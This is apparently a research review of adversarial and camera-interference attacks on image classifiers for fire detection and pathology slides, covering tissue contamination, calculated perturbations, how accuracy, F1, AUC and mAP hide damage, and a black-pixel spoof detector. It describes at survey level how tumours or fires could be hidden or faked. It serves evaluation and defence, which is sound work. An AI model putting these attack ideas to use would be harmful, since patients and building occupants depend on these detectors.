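Suppose half of all attempts produce dense stripes, which hide each tumour patch 95% of the time, and the other half produce weak stripes, which hide each patch 39% of the time. The average is still 67%, but all ten patches now disappear in about 30% of attempts. If the ten always disappeared or survived together, they would all disappear in 67% of attempts.

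Grouping has the opposite effect on ordinary false alarms, because a fold in the tissue or a smear of stain can spoil several neighbouring patches at once. If false patches came in groups of ten, at the same overall rate of 1 in 10,000, about 10% of healthy slides would contain one, instead of 63%. The gap between creating and hiding is therefore probably smaller than the simple calculation suggests, at least for small tumours.

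Ren and colleagues attacked one patch image at a time. A slide scanner takes many exposures and joins them, so a brief burst of interference would spoil only part of the slide. That could be enough to make the model report a tumour that isn't there. To hide a real tumour, the interference would have to occur during the exposures that contain it or last for the whole scan, and stripes across a whole scan would be obvious to anyone who opened the file.

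### What stray tissue does to a diagnosis

Tissue from one patient sometimes ends up on another patient's slide, for instance when a fragment floats off in a water bath that wasn't cleaned between samples. This contamination affects the model's input much as an injected image does, since a few patches show tissue that isn't the patient's. It isn't spoofing because it is accidental, and the scanner records the slide accurately.

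Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, tested how stray tissue fragments affect four attention-based models. Three worked on placentas: one detected damaged blood vessels, one estimated the length of the pregnancy, and one classified visible lesions. The fourth detected cancer in prostate biopsies. The researchers added patches from slides of other tissues, such as bladder, blood and colon, to each patient's set of patches, and kept all the patient's own patches unchanged.

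The prostate model was the most sensitive. It was right on 92.3% of the clean biopsies, but bladder tissue made it report cancer in healthy biopsies.

| Bladder tissue added to each biopsy | Healthy biopsies reported as cancer |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 314 (6%) |
| 10 random patches per 100 of the patient's | 51 of 314 (16%) |
| As many random patches as the patient's own | 197 of 314 (63%) |
| The 10 patches with the most attention weight | 306 of 316 (97%) |

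The last row is a worst case, because the researchers picked those ten patches by the weight the model had given them. A random fragment would rarely contain all ten. But the patches' combined area is far below the 1 mm² of an average real contaminant. The paper gives that combined area as 0.033 mm², although the stated patch size and magnification imply about 0.14 mm².

The bladder slide came from a low-grade bladder tumour, so "tumour" is a defensible answer by the image label. It is wrong by the scene label because the patient's prostate is healthy.

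All four models gave contaminants a large share of the attention weight, often more per patch than they gave the patient's own tissue. The pregnancy model gave the average prostate patch twice the weight of the average placenta patch. High weight did not always cause errors, though. The same model also gave umbilical cord a lot of weight, but this hardly affected its estimates.

Contamination also caused misses, which could not happen with maximum pooling. In the blood-vessel model, bladder, small bowel and fallopian tube led to false positives, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate led to false negatives. Adding 1 patch of prostate per 100 of placenta lowered the average of sensitivity and specificity from 74% to 69%, and adding 10 lowered it to nearly the 50% expected from guessing.

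Softmax probably explains much of this. Its weights always add up to 1, so any weight an added patch receives comes from the others. If patches with damaged vessels hold 60% of the weight and the added tissue takes half, the vessel patches are left with 30%. Under maximum pooling, an extra patch can raise a slide's score but never lower it. Under attention pooling, someone could hide a tumour by adding harmless-looking tissue that draws weight away from it. DSMIL should resist this better because half of its score is a maximum, though the contamination study did not include it.

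Some of the other errors barely showed in the usual scores. With 30 patches of bladder per 100 of placenta, the pregnancy model was wrong by 6.87 weeks on average, compared with 1.66 weeks on clean slides. R², a measure of how closely its estimates follow the true values, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72, because nearly all the estimates had shifted in the same direction. The paper is inconsistent about smaller amounts of bladder. Its abstract gives an average error of 2.37 weeks for 10%, but its main text gives 2.37 weeks for 5% and 3.36 weeks for 10%.

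The experiment is limited as evidence about real laboratories because the researchers used one slide for each kind of foreign tissue and added the patches in software. According to Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, mistakes can happen* (2024), it was the first study of how contamination affects machine-learning models, so there is little to compare it with. Irmakci and colleagues do cite a few real cases. In an earlier test on 80 Camelyon slides, one stray fragment caused a false diagnosis of metastatic breast cancer. A pancreatic cancer model's only false positive among 34 slides came from stomach tissue that the biopsy needle had picked up on its way.

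Irmakci and colleagues also estimate that up to 3% of slides contain foreign tissue, and that about 0.4% of those fragments carry a high risk of misdiagnosis. A hospital that produces a million slides a year could therefore expect up to 30,000 contaminated slides, up to 120 of them dangerous. Pathologists learn early in their training to recognise and ignore such fragments, and a review of 276 legal claims over misdiagnosis found only one that involved a stray fragment. A model trained only on placentas has not learned to do this. Irmakci and colleagues note that contamination already happens in practice, whereas nobody has yet observed a deliberate attack on pathology images outside research.

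### Tiny changes calculated from the model

Three further studies altered patches with adversarial patterns that the researchers calculated from the models' own weights. The results show how much a few bad patches can affect a slide's diagnosis after pooling, but not what someone could achieve by interfering with a camera, because the studies did not inject images.

Yao (2022), in *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification*, targeted CLAM, an attention-based model that distinguishes two types of lung cancer. Yao altered only the patches with the most attention weight, by about 3 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Changing fewer than 20 patches, out of an average of 13,255 per slide, significantly reduced accuracy. In most of the successful attacks, one or more of the altered patches received an extremely high share of the weight, which Yao calls "attention hijacking".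 Stronger changes eventually worked less well because the altered patches lost weight. Training on altered patches restored normal accuracy.

Both answers in that task are cancers, so the study cannot compare creating a tumour with hiding one. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) make that comparison possible in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*. They tested three pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on many slides and then adapted by developers to particular diagnoses. On each slide they picked one patch at random, about 0.1% of the total, and changed its pixels by at most 4 brightness steps. They calculated the change to move the model's summary of the slide as far as possible from its original value, without knowing the diagnostic task.

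The table shows accuracy at detecting tumours on Camelyon16 slides. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of calculating the change, and the last two columns show the results for the least and most damaging.

| Model | No attack | Least damaging method | Most damaging method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 84.3% | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| PRISM | 95.3% | 84.1% | 45.4% |
| TITAN | 98.3% | 73.6% | 41.8% |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy loss of up to 20%, but some losses in its results are far larger. TITAN lost 57 points here, and PRISM lost 62 on a task with twelve types of brain tumour. Even with the least damaging method, TITAN lost 25 points on Camelyon16. The damage varied widely between tasks, and CHIEF lost at most 5 points on any of the five tasks other than Camelyon16.

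Normal slides were easier to flip than tumour slides, as expected under the one-positive-patch rule. Camelyon16 has 239 normal and 160 tumour slides, so a model that reported a tumour on every slide would be right about 40% of the time. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of altered patches from one to eight, the accuracy of all three models converged on 36% to 43%. This is consistent with the attack making nearly every normal slide look cancerous while leaving most tumour diagnoses unchanged, but the paper does not publish the counts needed to confirm this.

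The asymmetry had exceptions. In some tumour slides, altering a single normal patch made the model report no tumour. Maximum pooling could not produce that result, but these models combine patches with large learned networks in which any patch can affect the total.

Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, used the older method of averaging patch scores, taking 100 random patches per slide. They compared how well ResNet, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer distinguished three types of kidney cancer. Before the attack, both had an AUC of 0.96. Under the strongest of the three main attacks, ResNet fell to 0.43 and the transformer to 0.83. On stomach cancer, ResNet fell from 0.78 to 0.00, so it ranked the slides in exactly the wrong order.

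They concluded that pathology software should use vision transformers, but that advice applies to very faint changes. Their strongest main attack had a strength of 0.0015, about a ninetieth of the level at which a doctor could see the noise on the transformer's images. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, this is less than half a brightness step, and rounding would erase it when software saved an ordinary image file. At a strength of 0.1, close to the visible level, most attacks succeeded on 52% to 64% of patches, whichever network they targeted. PRISM and TITAN, which Liu and colleagues found fragile, are also built on vision transformers, and the change to their patches was about ten times as strong as 0.0015.

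### From calculated patterns to a camera

Interference with a camera could hardly reproduce such precise patterns, which depend on differences of a few brightness steps. The shifts and false colours in Köhler and colleagues' injected pictures would ruin them. Even slight noise disrupted Liu and colleagues' patterns. When they added random noise of at most 1 step to every patch as a defence, TITAN's accuracy under attack rose from 42.8% to 98.5%, slightly above its normal level. They did not test this defence against an attacker who had allowed for the noise.

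The same defence would do little against an injected tumour. A clearly visible shape can differ from its background by dozens of brightness steps, so noise of 1 step would barely alter it. Good results against calculated patterns may therefore give false confidence that the defence also works against a spoofed camera.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack a little closer to what a camera might do. One fixed, faint noise pattern degrades several foundation models, including some not used to develop it, on many different images. An attacker would not need access to the target model, but would still have to reproduce the pattern accurately. The tests cover only single patches, so the effect on a slide's diagnosis is inferred from how pooling works.

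Foreign tissue is the better guide to the effect of an injected tumour, since both put a recognisable shape into a few patches and leave the rest alone. The comparison is imperfect because Irmakci and colleagues added cleanly scanned tissue, while an injected pattern passes through a disturbed sensor. The pattern may therefore look wrong enough to score lower, or strange enough to receive more attention weight.

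Neither these studies nor the one by Ren and colleagues tested how a false pattern sent through a camera affects the diagnosis of a whole slide. Ren and colleagues attacked microscope cameras, whereas slide models usually receive their images from scanners. It is still unknown whether interference can put a convincing tumour into a scanner's output, or whether a pooled model would then report it.

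## How standard scores hide the damage

When Ren and colleagues attacked the camera in their fire test, YOLOv5's accuracy fell from 79% to 15%. A building or hospital could face the same attacks with almost no change in its scores. Whether the damage shows depends on which images people test, how they label and mix them, and what each scoring formula leaves out. Counts worked out from the fire test can show most of these effects.

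### Clean test scores stay the same

A published score comes from a fixed set of test images. If none of those images were spoofed, spoofing a camera later cannot change the score, because the model's answers to the test images stay the same. YOLOv5's reported clean accuracy remains 78.5% even when an attacker makes it miss nine fires in ten.

Models that do better on clean images don't always do better under attack. In Liu and colleagues' Camelyon16 test, TITAN was more accurate than CHIEF on clean slides but less accurate under the most damaging attack, so a hospital that chose between them by clean accuracy would have picked the model more vulnerable to that attack.

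### Rare attacks disappear in the average

A test that does include spoofed images can still hide them among the clean ones. If s is the share of spoofed images in the test, YOLOv5's overall accuracy is

accuracy = 0.785 − 0.635 × s

because each spoofed image lowers the expected accuracy from 78.5% to 15%.

| Share of images spoofed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78.5% |
| 1% | 77.9% |
| 10% | 72.2% |
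| 50% | 46.8% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

Spoofing 1% of the images lowers overall accuracy by about 0.6 points. That is less than the standard error, the typical size of random variation in the score, which is about 2.9 points with 200 test images. An attacker would have to spoof roughly 9% of the images before the drop exceeded two standard errors. A tester who already knew the clean accuracy would need about 17,000 labelled images to detect a 1% attack with the same confidence.

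Averaging over cameras hides the damage in the same way. If an attacker spoofs one of a building's 100 cameras, overall accuracy falls by about 0.6 points, but the people in that camera's room have a detector that is wrong 85% of the time.

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) lists careless averaging over a whole dataset among 37 sources of error in scoring image models. In one of its examples, correct results on large structures in some images hide errors on small structures in others. Similarly, the detectors in Sandireddy's tests caught over 99% of the images that showed both fire and smoke, which kept the overall figure on target and hid the weak results on smoke-only images.

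### Rare fires make misses almost invisible

Half the pictures in the fire test showed a fire. A camera in a building might record one for a few minutes in several years, or never. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write accuracy in a form that shows why this matters:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

Here π is the prevalence, the share of images that show a fire, and specificity is 1 minus the false alarm rate. When π is small, recall has little effect on accuracy.

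Suppose a camera records 100,000 frames, 100 of which show fire, and the detector has the same clean recall (63%) and specificity (94%) as in the test.

1. In the clean condition, it finds 63 fire frames and correctly stays silent on 93,906 others. That makes 93,969 right answers, an accuracy of 93.97%.
2. A hiding attack on every fire frame lowers recall to 8%. The detector now finds 8 fire frames, and its accuracy is 93.91%.
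3. A detector that never reports a fire is right on all 99,900 fire-free frames, so its accuracy is 99.9%.

The attack cuts recall by 55 points but accuracy by only 0.055 points, and the useless detector has the highest accuracy of the three. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) expresses this as a limit, with accuracy approaching specificity as positives become rarer.

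Precision has the opposite problem, because it falls steeply when positives become rare even if the detector behaves as before. YOLOv5's clean precision was 91% on the balanced pictures. On the 100,000 frames it would be about 1%, since 5,994 of its 6,057 alarms would be false. Baygin and colleagues show the same effect with recall at 80% and specificity at 90%. When the share of positives fell from a half to one in a thousand, precision fell from 88.9% to 0.8% and F1 from 84.2% to 1.6%. A tester who compares clean scores from a balanced collection with attacked scores from a real building could therefore blame an attack for a drop caused entirely by the lower share of positives.

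### Creating and hiding attacks in one score

Ren and colleagues published one set of scores for both kinds of attack. Each kind changed a different half of the pictures, so readers can calculate separate scores by combining the attacked results for one half with the clean results for the other.

| Condition | Fires missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37 | 6 | 78.5% | 75% |
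| Creating attacks only | 37 | 78 | 42.5% | 52% |
| Hiding attacks only | 92 | 6 | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 92 | 78 | 15% | 9% |

Accuracy counts every error equally, so it fell more under the creating attacks, which added 72 false alarms, than under the hiding attacks, which added 55 misses. F1 fell far more under the hiding attacks because it depends heavily on true positives, which those attacks cut from 63 to 8. The creating attacks left true positives unchanged.

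Accuracy and F1 differ in the same way in all four fire tests. In the pathology test, accuracy can't distinguish hiding attacks from creating attacks. It would have been 52.5% with hiding attacks alone and between 51% and 53.5% with creating attacks alone. F1 would have been about 41% with hiding attacks and 55% with creating attacks.

Mixing the attacks also conceals them from anyone who only counts alarms. FireNet raised 70 alarms on the clean D-Fire pictures and 74 under attack. But 65 of the 70 alarms on clean pictures were for real fires, compared with only 4 of the 74 under attack. The hiding attacks removed nearly all the true alarms, and the creating attacks replaced them with false ones.

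### Precision when a detector goes quiet

The rainbow bands raised YOLOv8n's precision but also made it miss more objects. In a more extreme hypothetical case, a detector faces 100 fires and raises 100 alarms, 80 of them correct. Interference then lowers all its confidence scores, so that only 11 alarms remain, 10 of them correct. Its precision rises from 80% to 91%, but it misses 90 fires instead of 20.

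If a detector raises no alarms, its precision is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Evaluation software may report 0, report 1 or leave the value out, and this choice can distort an average over several cameras. Suppose ten cameras each have a precision of 70% and an attacker blinds one so that it raises no alarms. The average stays at 70% if the software skips the missing value, falls to 63% if it counts the value as 0, and rises to 73% if it counts the value as 1.

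### What F1 leaves out

F1 would expose both of those quiet detectors because it includes recall, but its formula leaves out true negatives. Baygin and colleagues held true positives at 90, misses at 10 and false alarms at 10, and varied only the true negatives, from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 90%, even though the false alarm rate fell from every negative image to about one in a thousand.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. It rose from −0.10 to 0.90 over the same range.

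This matters most in a test that contains only creating attacks. If none of the 100 test pictures shows a real fire, there are no true positives, so F1 is 0 whether the detector reports an injected flame in 1 picture or in 78. The false alarm rate would be 1% in the first case and 78% in the second.

F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, the same predictions gave an F1 of 72.7% when the rare class was positive and 98.4% when the common class was. A paper that calculated F1 for "no fire" instead of "fire" could report an excellent score for a detector that misses many fires.

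### Scores that average over thresholds

AUC and mAP don't depend on any single alarm threshold, which makes them convenient for comparing models. But a fire alarm runs at one threshold, and interference can do a lot of harm there without changing either score much.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If interference halved every score a detector gave, the order and the AUC would stay the same. But an image that used to score 0.9 would score 0.45, and at a threshold of 0.5 the alarm would never sound.

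*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its estimates by 100 would not change the AUC, but doctors following the model would then advise even patients at extremely high risk against major surgery.

Smaller versions of this problem occur without interference. Sandireddy's two detectors had almost identical AUCs, 0.993 for YOLOv8n and 0.995 for YOLOv5s. But to miss no more than 5% of images with fire or smoke, YOLOv8n needed a threshold of about 0.28 and YOLOv5s needed one of about 0.42.

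Researchers disagree about whether AUC is misleading when positives are rare. According to *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, AUC then gets close to 1 for nearly every model, even when the models differ in how they handle extreme cases. Van Calster and colleagues don't consider AUC misleading, because it measures how well a model separates positives from negatives. They think the mistake is expecting it to measure usefulness as well.

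The second view seems right about what AUC measures, but that doesn't justify judging an alarm by AUC alone. An attack that lowers all scores together silences the alarm while leaving the separation between fire and non-fire scores intact.

Average precision, the basis of mAP, also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them would barely change it. It can also hide a confident false detection that could trigger a needless evacuation. A detector that draws 100 boxes, all correct, has an average precision of 100%. If an injected flame then outscores all of them, average precision in its usual smoothed form falls only to 99%, because 100 of the 101 boxes are still correct.

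Interference that changes how detections rank by confidence lowers mAP, but not always in proportion to the harm at the confidence threshold in use. Under the rainbow bands, YOLOv8n lost far more recall than mAP. In a detector for fire and smoke, mAP averages the two classes, so a drop in average precision for fire alone lowers mAP by only half as much.

Unlike AUC, average precision depends on the share of positive images in the test set. When Baygin and colleagues reduced that share from 50% to 1% without changing the distribution of scores within each class, AUC stayed at 0.866 and average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Comparing clean and attacked mAP is therefore fair only if both test sets contain the same mix of images.

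### Frames and alarms

No fire station would accept 5,994 false alarms in 100,000 frames. Real systems combine frames before they raise an alarm, which changes what a tester should count. Vento argues in *Event Detection in Videos* (2026) that developers must define an event before they can count errors. Even a count of the people who entered a scene can differ for the same video, depending on what counts as one entry.

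*A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection* (2026) describes a system that runs YOLOv8n on video from many cameras and filters the detections. One filter removes indicator lights and reflections by discarding boxes in which nothing moves. Another ignores areas that the operator has marked as normally hot, such as a furnace. The system also enhances dark images and, by default, raises an alarm only after a detection has lasted two seconds.

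On eight cameras not used in training, 18.3% of the plain detector's alarms were false. The motion filter cut this to 8.4%, the marked areas to 6.5%, and the other two stages to 6.1%. The paper calls this figure a false-alarm rate, but it is 1 minus precision, because the paper divides false alarms by all alarms rather than by the number of fire-free scenes.

The same paper gives frame counts for the full system, and they look much better.

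| What someone counts | False share |
|---|---|
| Fire-free frames in which the system reported fire or smoke | 103 of 94,920 (0.11%) |
| All frames in which it reported fire or smoke | 103 of 5,336 (1.9%) |
| All alarms | 6.1% |

The two lower rows both measure how often a report was wrong, but the figure for alarms is three times the figure for frames. This is probably because a real fire stays in view for many frames, each adding a correct detection, while a false alarm may last only a few seconds. When alarms are counted instead of frames, a real fire and a false alarm have equal weight.

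Accuracy by frame was 99.2%, which also shows the effect of rare positives, since a system that never reported anything would have reached 94.3%.

These figures come from the clean condition. The filters targeted lamps, furnaces and flicker, so the drop to 6.1% is not evidence that they would stop an injected flame.

A false flame lasting ten seconds might cause an evacuation without visibly changing frame accuracy. When the system handled eight cameras at once, it analysed 11 to 13 frames a second from each. At 12 a second, one camera supplies about 1.04 million frames a day, and the false flame would appear in 120 of them, or about 0.012%.

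Recall by event can also hide a late alarm. Suppose a hiding attack conceals a ten-minute fire for the first two minutes, and the detector then finds it in every remaining frame. Recall is 80% by frame and 100% by event, but neither number shows that the alarm came two minutes late. A test of hiding attacks therefore also needs to report the time from the start of the fire to the alarm.

The same gap appears outside fire detection. *From Frames to Events* (2026) examined models that look for abnormal human behaviour in video. On one benchmark, all the leading models had a frame-level AUC above 61%, but fewer than 10% of the events they reported were real, even when an overlap in time of only 20% counted as a match. An AUC of 61% is not much better than guessing, so the frame scores already gave reason for concern. The paper's explanation of the gap also applies to fire alarms. A model that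 flickers between "normal" and "abnormal" can have a good frame score and still produce many false alarms, because a hundred scattered false frames could cause a hundred alarms, while a hundred in a row cause only one.

Requiring agreement over several frames removes much of this flicker. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) reports that a series of filters, including confirmation over time, cut its system's false-alarm rate for fire and smoke from 52% to 4%. This result can be compared with the fall from 18.3% to 6.1% only if both studies divide by the same total.

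Large frame counts can also make a result look more certain than it is. Frames from one camera share the same room, lighting and lens, so 100,000 frames from eight cameras carry much less information than 100,000 separate scenes. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with 700 measurements from 10 people, a model that was right for 7 of the 10 people had an accuracy of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%.

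### Why accuracy collapsed in the published test

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all collapsed in Ren and colleagues' experiment. One could therefore object that the standard scores hid nothing, since anyone who read the paper saw the damage.

The objection is correct about that experiment, in which the researchers attacked every picture, used equal numbers of pictures with and without fire, and scored the detector's answers against what was in the scene. The table changes one of these conditions at a time and keeps the detector's behaviour the same.

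| Test design | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 78.5% | 15% |
| Only 1% of the pictures attacked | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| Only 1 picture in 1,000 shows a fire | 94.0% | 22.0% |
| Image labels instead of scene labels | 78.5% | 85% |

When only 1% of the pictures are attacked, accuracy barely drops. Making fires rare in the test hides less of the damage. Accuracy still collapses, but only because the attacks that create false fires cause errors on fire-free pictures, which now make up almost the whole test. The attacks that hide real fires account for less than 0.1 of the 72 percentage points lost, so a tester who used them alone would see accuracy stay at about 94%.

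Changing the labels makes the attack look like an improvement because the 170 wrong answers become right. This assumes that annotators would accept every injected flame as a fire and would see no fire behind the stripes. If they could still see all the fires, accuracy would be 43%, a clear drop but a much smaller one than the fall to 15%.

The published design therefore works for testing whether an attack succeeds, but it can't show how much an operator would notice, because a building has few fires, few or no attacks, and usually nobody comparing each camera frame with the room.

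### Guidance on choosing scores

Many researchers choose scores by habit. Reinke and colleagues looked at 138 medical image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022. The organisers of 24% of the competitions justified their scores by common practice, and the organisers of more than half gave no reason (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025, *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*).

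The main attempt to change this is *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Methods* in 2024), a set of recommendations that more than 70 specialists settled through repeated surveys and votes. Users first describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties such as how rare positive cases are and whether one kind of error is worse than another. They then follow decision trees to suitable scores.

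Several of its recommendations address the problems described above:

- Use several scores that measure different things, because no single one covers everything.
- Report each class separately, since a score for all classes together can conceal failure on one of them.
- When positives are rare, consider scores that don't change with prevalence, such as balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.
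- Where errors differ in seriousness, use expected cost, which gives each kind of error its own weight.
- For object detection, avoid accuracy, specificity and AUC, which all need true negatives.

Van Calster and colleagues go further than *Metrics Reloaded* in rejecting familiar scores, although several of these researchers, including Van Calster, worked on both papers. They assessed 32 measures by two criteria. First, wrong probabilities should not score better on average than the correct ones. Second, a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both, but *Metrics Reloaded* includes it among the scores for single classes.

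Van Calster and colleagues also found that accuracy, balanced accuracy and every other score based on yes-or-no answers fail the first criterion at most of the thresholds doctors would use. They recommend AUC, net benefit and two plots, one comparing predicted risks with observed outcomes and one showing the scores for each group. Net benefit is the share of all cases that are true positives minus the share that are false positives, with false positives weighted by how harmful they are.

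Their advice concerns models that estimate a patient's risk, which a doctor can weigh with other evidence. It applies less directly to a fire alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold. AUC, their first recommendation, could stay the same under an attack that lowers all scores together, though the plot of scores should reveal the drop. Both sets of recommendations cover how to score a given set of test images, and no score can reveal spoofing if those images are all clean.

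### Which scores show the damage

The table shows several scores for two attacks on the earlier example of 100,000 frames with 100 fires. The first is a hiding attack on every fire frame, and the second injects flames into 1% of the fire-free frames (999 frames).

| Score | Clean | Fires hidden | Flames injected into 1% of fire-free frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.97% | 93.91% | 93.25% |
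| Precision | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.5% | 51.0% | 78.1% |
| Miss rate | 37% | 92% | 37% |
| False alarm rate, all fire-free frames | 6% | 6% | 6.7% |
| False alarm rate, attacked frames only | – | – | 78% |

The miss rate and balanced accuracy clearly reveal the hiding attack. Precision and F1 also fall by a large factor, but they start so low that the change is easy to overlook. The injected flames barely affect any score that covers all the frames, and only the false alarm rate for the attacked frames shows their effect.

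The clearest evidence of damage is the miss rate on positives when an attack hides them and the false alarm rate on negatives when an attack makes them look positive, both measured at the threshold the system uses. Each rate requires labeled scenes and a comparison with the rate on the same scenes without an attack. Neither rate depends on how rare fires or attacks are, so a building manager can use results that a laboratory measured on a balanced test.

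Balanced accuracy is less informative because it combines the two rates into one number. It can also be fairly high when nearly every alarm is false. The clean detector in the table has a balanced accuracy of 78.5%, but 99% of its alarms are false. Precision is therefore still useful, as long as the tester calculates it for a realistic share of fires.

Which attack is worse depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. On the balanced pictures, the hiding attacks added 55 misses and the creating attacks added 72 false alarms, so hiding was worse if a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. In a building where one frame in 1,000 shows a fire and an attacker could spoof every frame, that threshold would be about 1,300, because there are so many more fire-free frames in which to create a false alarm. A missed fire could well be that much worse, but that is a judgement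 about lives, property and wasted call-outs.

The weight given to misses also affects the choice of threshold. Baygin and colleagues compared five ways of setting one on the same scores, counting each miss as 20 false alarms. The threshold with the best F1, 73.8%, had the highest weighted error total of the five, 473.5 per 1,000 cases. The one chosen to keep recall at 95% had the lowest total, 274, although its F1 was only 51.5%. A developer who tunes a detector for F1 may therefore start with more misses than necessary, even before anyone interferes with the camera.

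If researchers publish the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each condition and type of attack, readers can calculate scores the paper leaves out.

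## Checking whether the image is genuine

A fire detector or pathology classifier scores what a picture shows, so checking whether the picture is genuine requires a separate classifier. That classifier can miss a spoofed image or flag a genuine one. A more sensitive threshold catches more spoofed images but also flags more genuine ones, just as a more sensitive fire detector misses fewer fires but raises more false alarms.

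When a check flags an image as possibly fake, there may still be a real fire. If the system ignored every flagged image, anyone who could trigger the check could also silence the alarm during a fire. It is more useful to treat a flag as a reason to send someone to look or to consult another sensor.

### Pixels that light never reaches

Many image sensors have a few columns of optically black pixels, which sit under a light-proof shield. The camera uses them to measure the signal its circuits produce in the dark, then subtracts that amount from the picture. Unlike the values of ordinary pixels, theirs should stay near a stable baseline whatever the scene, so a tester can use them as a reference. Interference that corrupts a row of the picture also disturbs the black pixels in that row, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues used this effect to build a detection method.

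1. Without an attack, a black pixel's value K is only noise, n. The function N(x) gives the probability that the noise is no higher than x.
2. The designer sets a threshold θ that noise alone seldom exceeds. If N(θ) is 0.999, one genuine reading in 1,000 exceeds it.
3. Interference raises the value by δ, so K = n + δ. The change escapes detection if n + δ is no higher than θ, which has probability N(θ − δ).
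4. An attacker who wants a visible pattern has to alter many rows. If the noise in each row is independent, the chance of escaping detection over r rows is N(θ − δ)^r.

If weak interference escapes detection in any one row 90% of the time, it escapes 35% of the time over 10 rows, 0.5% over 50 rows, and about 0.003% over 100 rows. The paper's formula sets N(θ) equal to a small tolerance, which would put the threshold below almost every genuine reading. The method makes sense only if N(θ) is close to 1.

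Checking more rows also creates more chances for a false flag. The sensor in most of the tests has 1,944 rows, and a high reading in any one of them flags the frame. To flag no more than 2.7% of genuine frames, each row could exceed the threshold only about 14 times in a million, again assuming independent rows. That assumption is generous for both false flags and detection. Electrical noise from a nearby motor could raise many rows together, and r counts only the rows in which the interference reaches the black pixels.

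### The test on four sensors

Zhang and colleagues connected a CMOS camera sensor to a small computer and disturbed the cable between them. They varied the strength, duration, distance and angle of the interference, the cable's length, and the sensor's temperature, from 14 to 50 °C. Manufacturers seldom give users access to the real black pixels, so the researchers covered ordinary pixels with opaque material and read their raw values. The covered pixels differ from real black pixels only in the shield, but they are still a substitute.

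Interference pushed a few of the covered pixels to extreme values instead of shifting them all. The median pixel value barely moved, from 16 to 18, but the standard deviation rose from an average of 1.5 to 40.4. The researchers therefore used the standard deviation to score each frame.

They reported two measures of how well this score separates attacked frames from genuine ones. ROC-AUC, also used for the slide models, is here the chance that a random attacked frame scores higher than a random genuine one. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacked frames the check misses equals the share of genuine frames it flags.

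| Sensor | ROC-AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 99.6% | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 98.0% | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 99.2% | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 99.1% | 0.012 |

The paper's abstract gives the equal error rate as "as low as 0.027", which is the figure for the default sensor, the OV5647, but two other sensors had lower rates. The researchers chose the threshold for each rate using the same frames they then scored. The thresholds ranged from 3.0 to 5.8, so a value that suits one sensor could work badly on another.

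The miss rate also depends on the strength of the attack. With the source 20 cm away, the stripes disappeared from the picture and the black pixels looked normal. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat not flagging these frames as correct, since the attack had no visible effect. Using fewer rows weakened the check. The simpler rule of flagging any high reading had an equal error rate of 0.084 with a random 1% of the rows and 0.188 with only three or four rows. The full check took about 0.14 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for live video.

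All four sensors are CMOS models, but Ren and colleagues used a CCD camera for their fire and pathology tests. They suggested monitoring black pixels as a defence but did not test it. In a CCD sensor, interference affects one pixel at a time, so a false flame in the middle of the picture might not disturb the shielded black pixels at the edge. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method needs separate validation on CCD sensors. The check with the best published error rates has therefore not been tested against the attack that did the most measured damage to fire detectors.

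### Turning thousands of flags into a few

At one frame per second, a camera records 86,400 frames a day, so even a false flag rate of 2.7% would produce about 2,333 false flags daily. If someone spoofed the camera for ten minutes one day, about 584 of that day's 2,900 flags would be correct. On days without spoofing, all the flags would be false.

A system can cut the number by requiring several flagged frames in a row. The table assumes that errors in different frames are independent.

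| Flagged frames required in a row | False flags | Chance of catching a spoof that lasts exactly that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,333 a day | 97% |
| 3 | 1.7 a day | 92% |
| 5 | 1 in about two years | 87% |

For video at 30 frames per second, Zhang and colleagues raise 0.027 to the power of 30 and get about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁸. They give this as both the chance that an attack escapes for a whole second and the chance of a whole second of false flags. Those two results require different rules for reporting an attack. If one flagged frame is enough, almost no attack escapes for a whole second, but 56% of the seconds in genuine video contain a false flag. If all 30 frames must be flagged, there are almost no false reports, but the check misses 56% of attacks that last a second. A majority vote, which they also suggest, would make both error rates tiny if the frames were independent.

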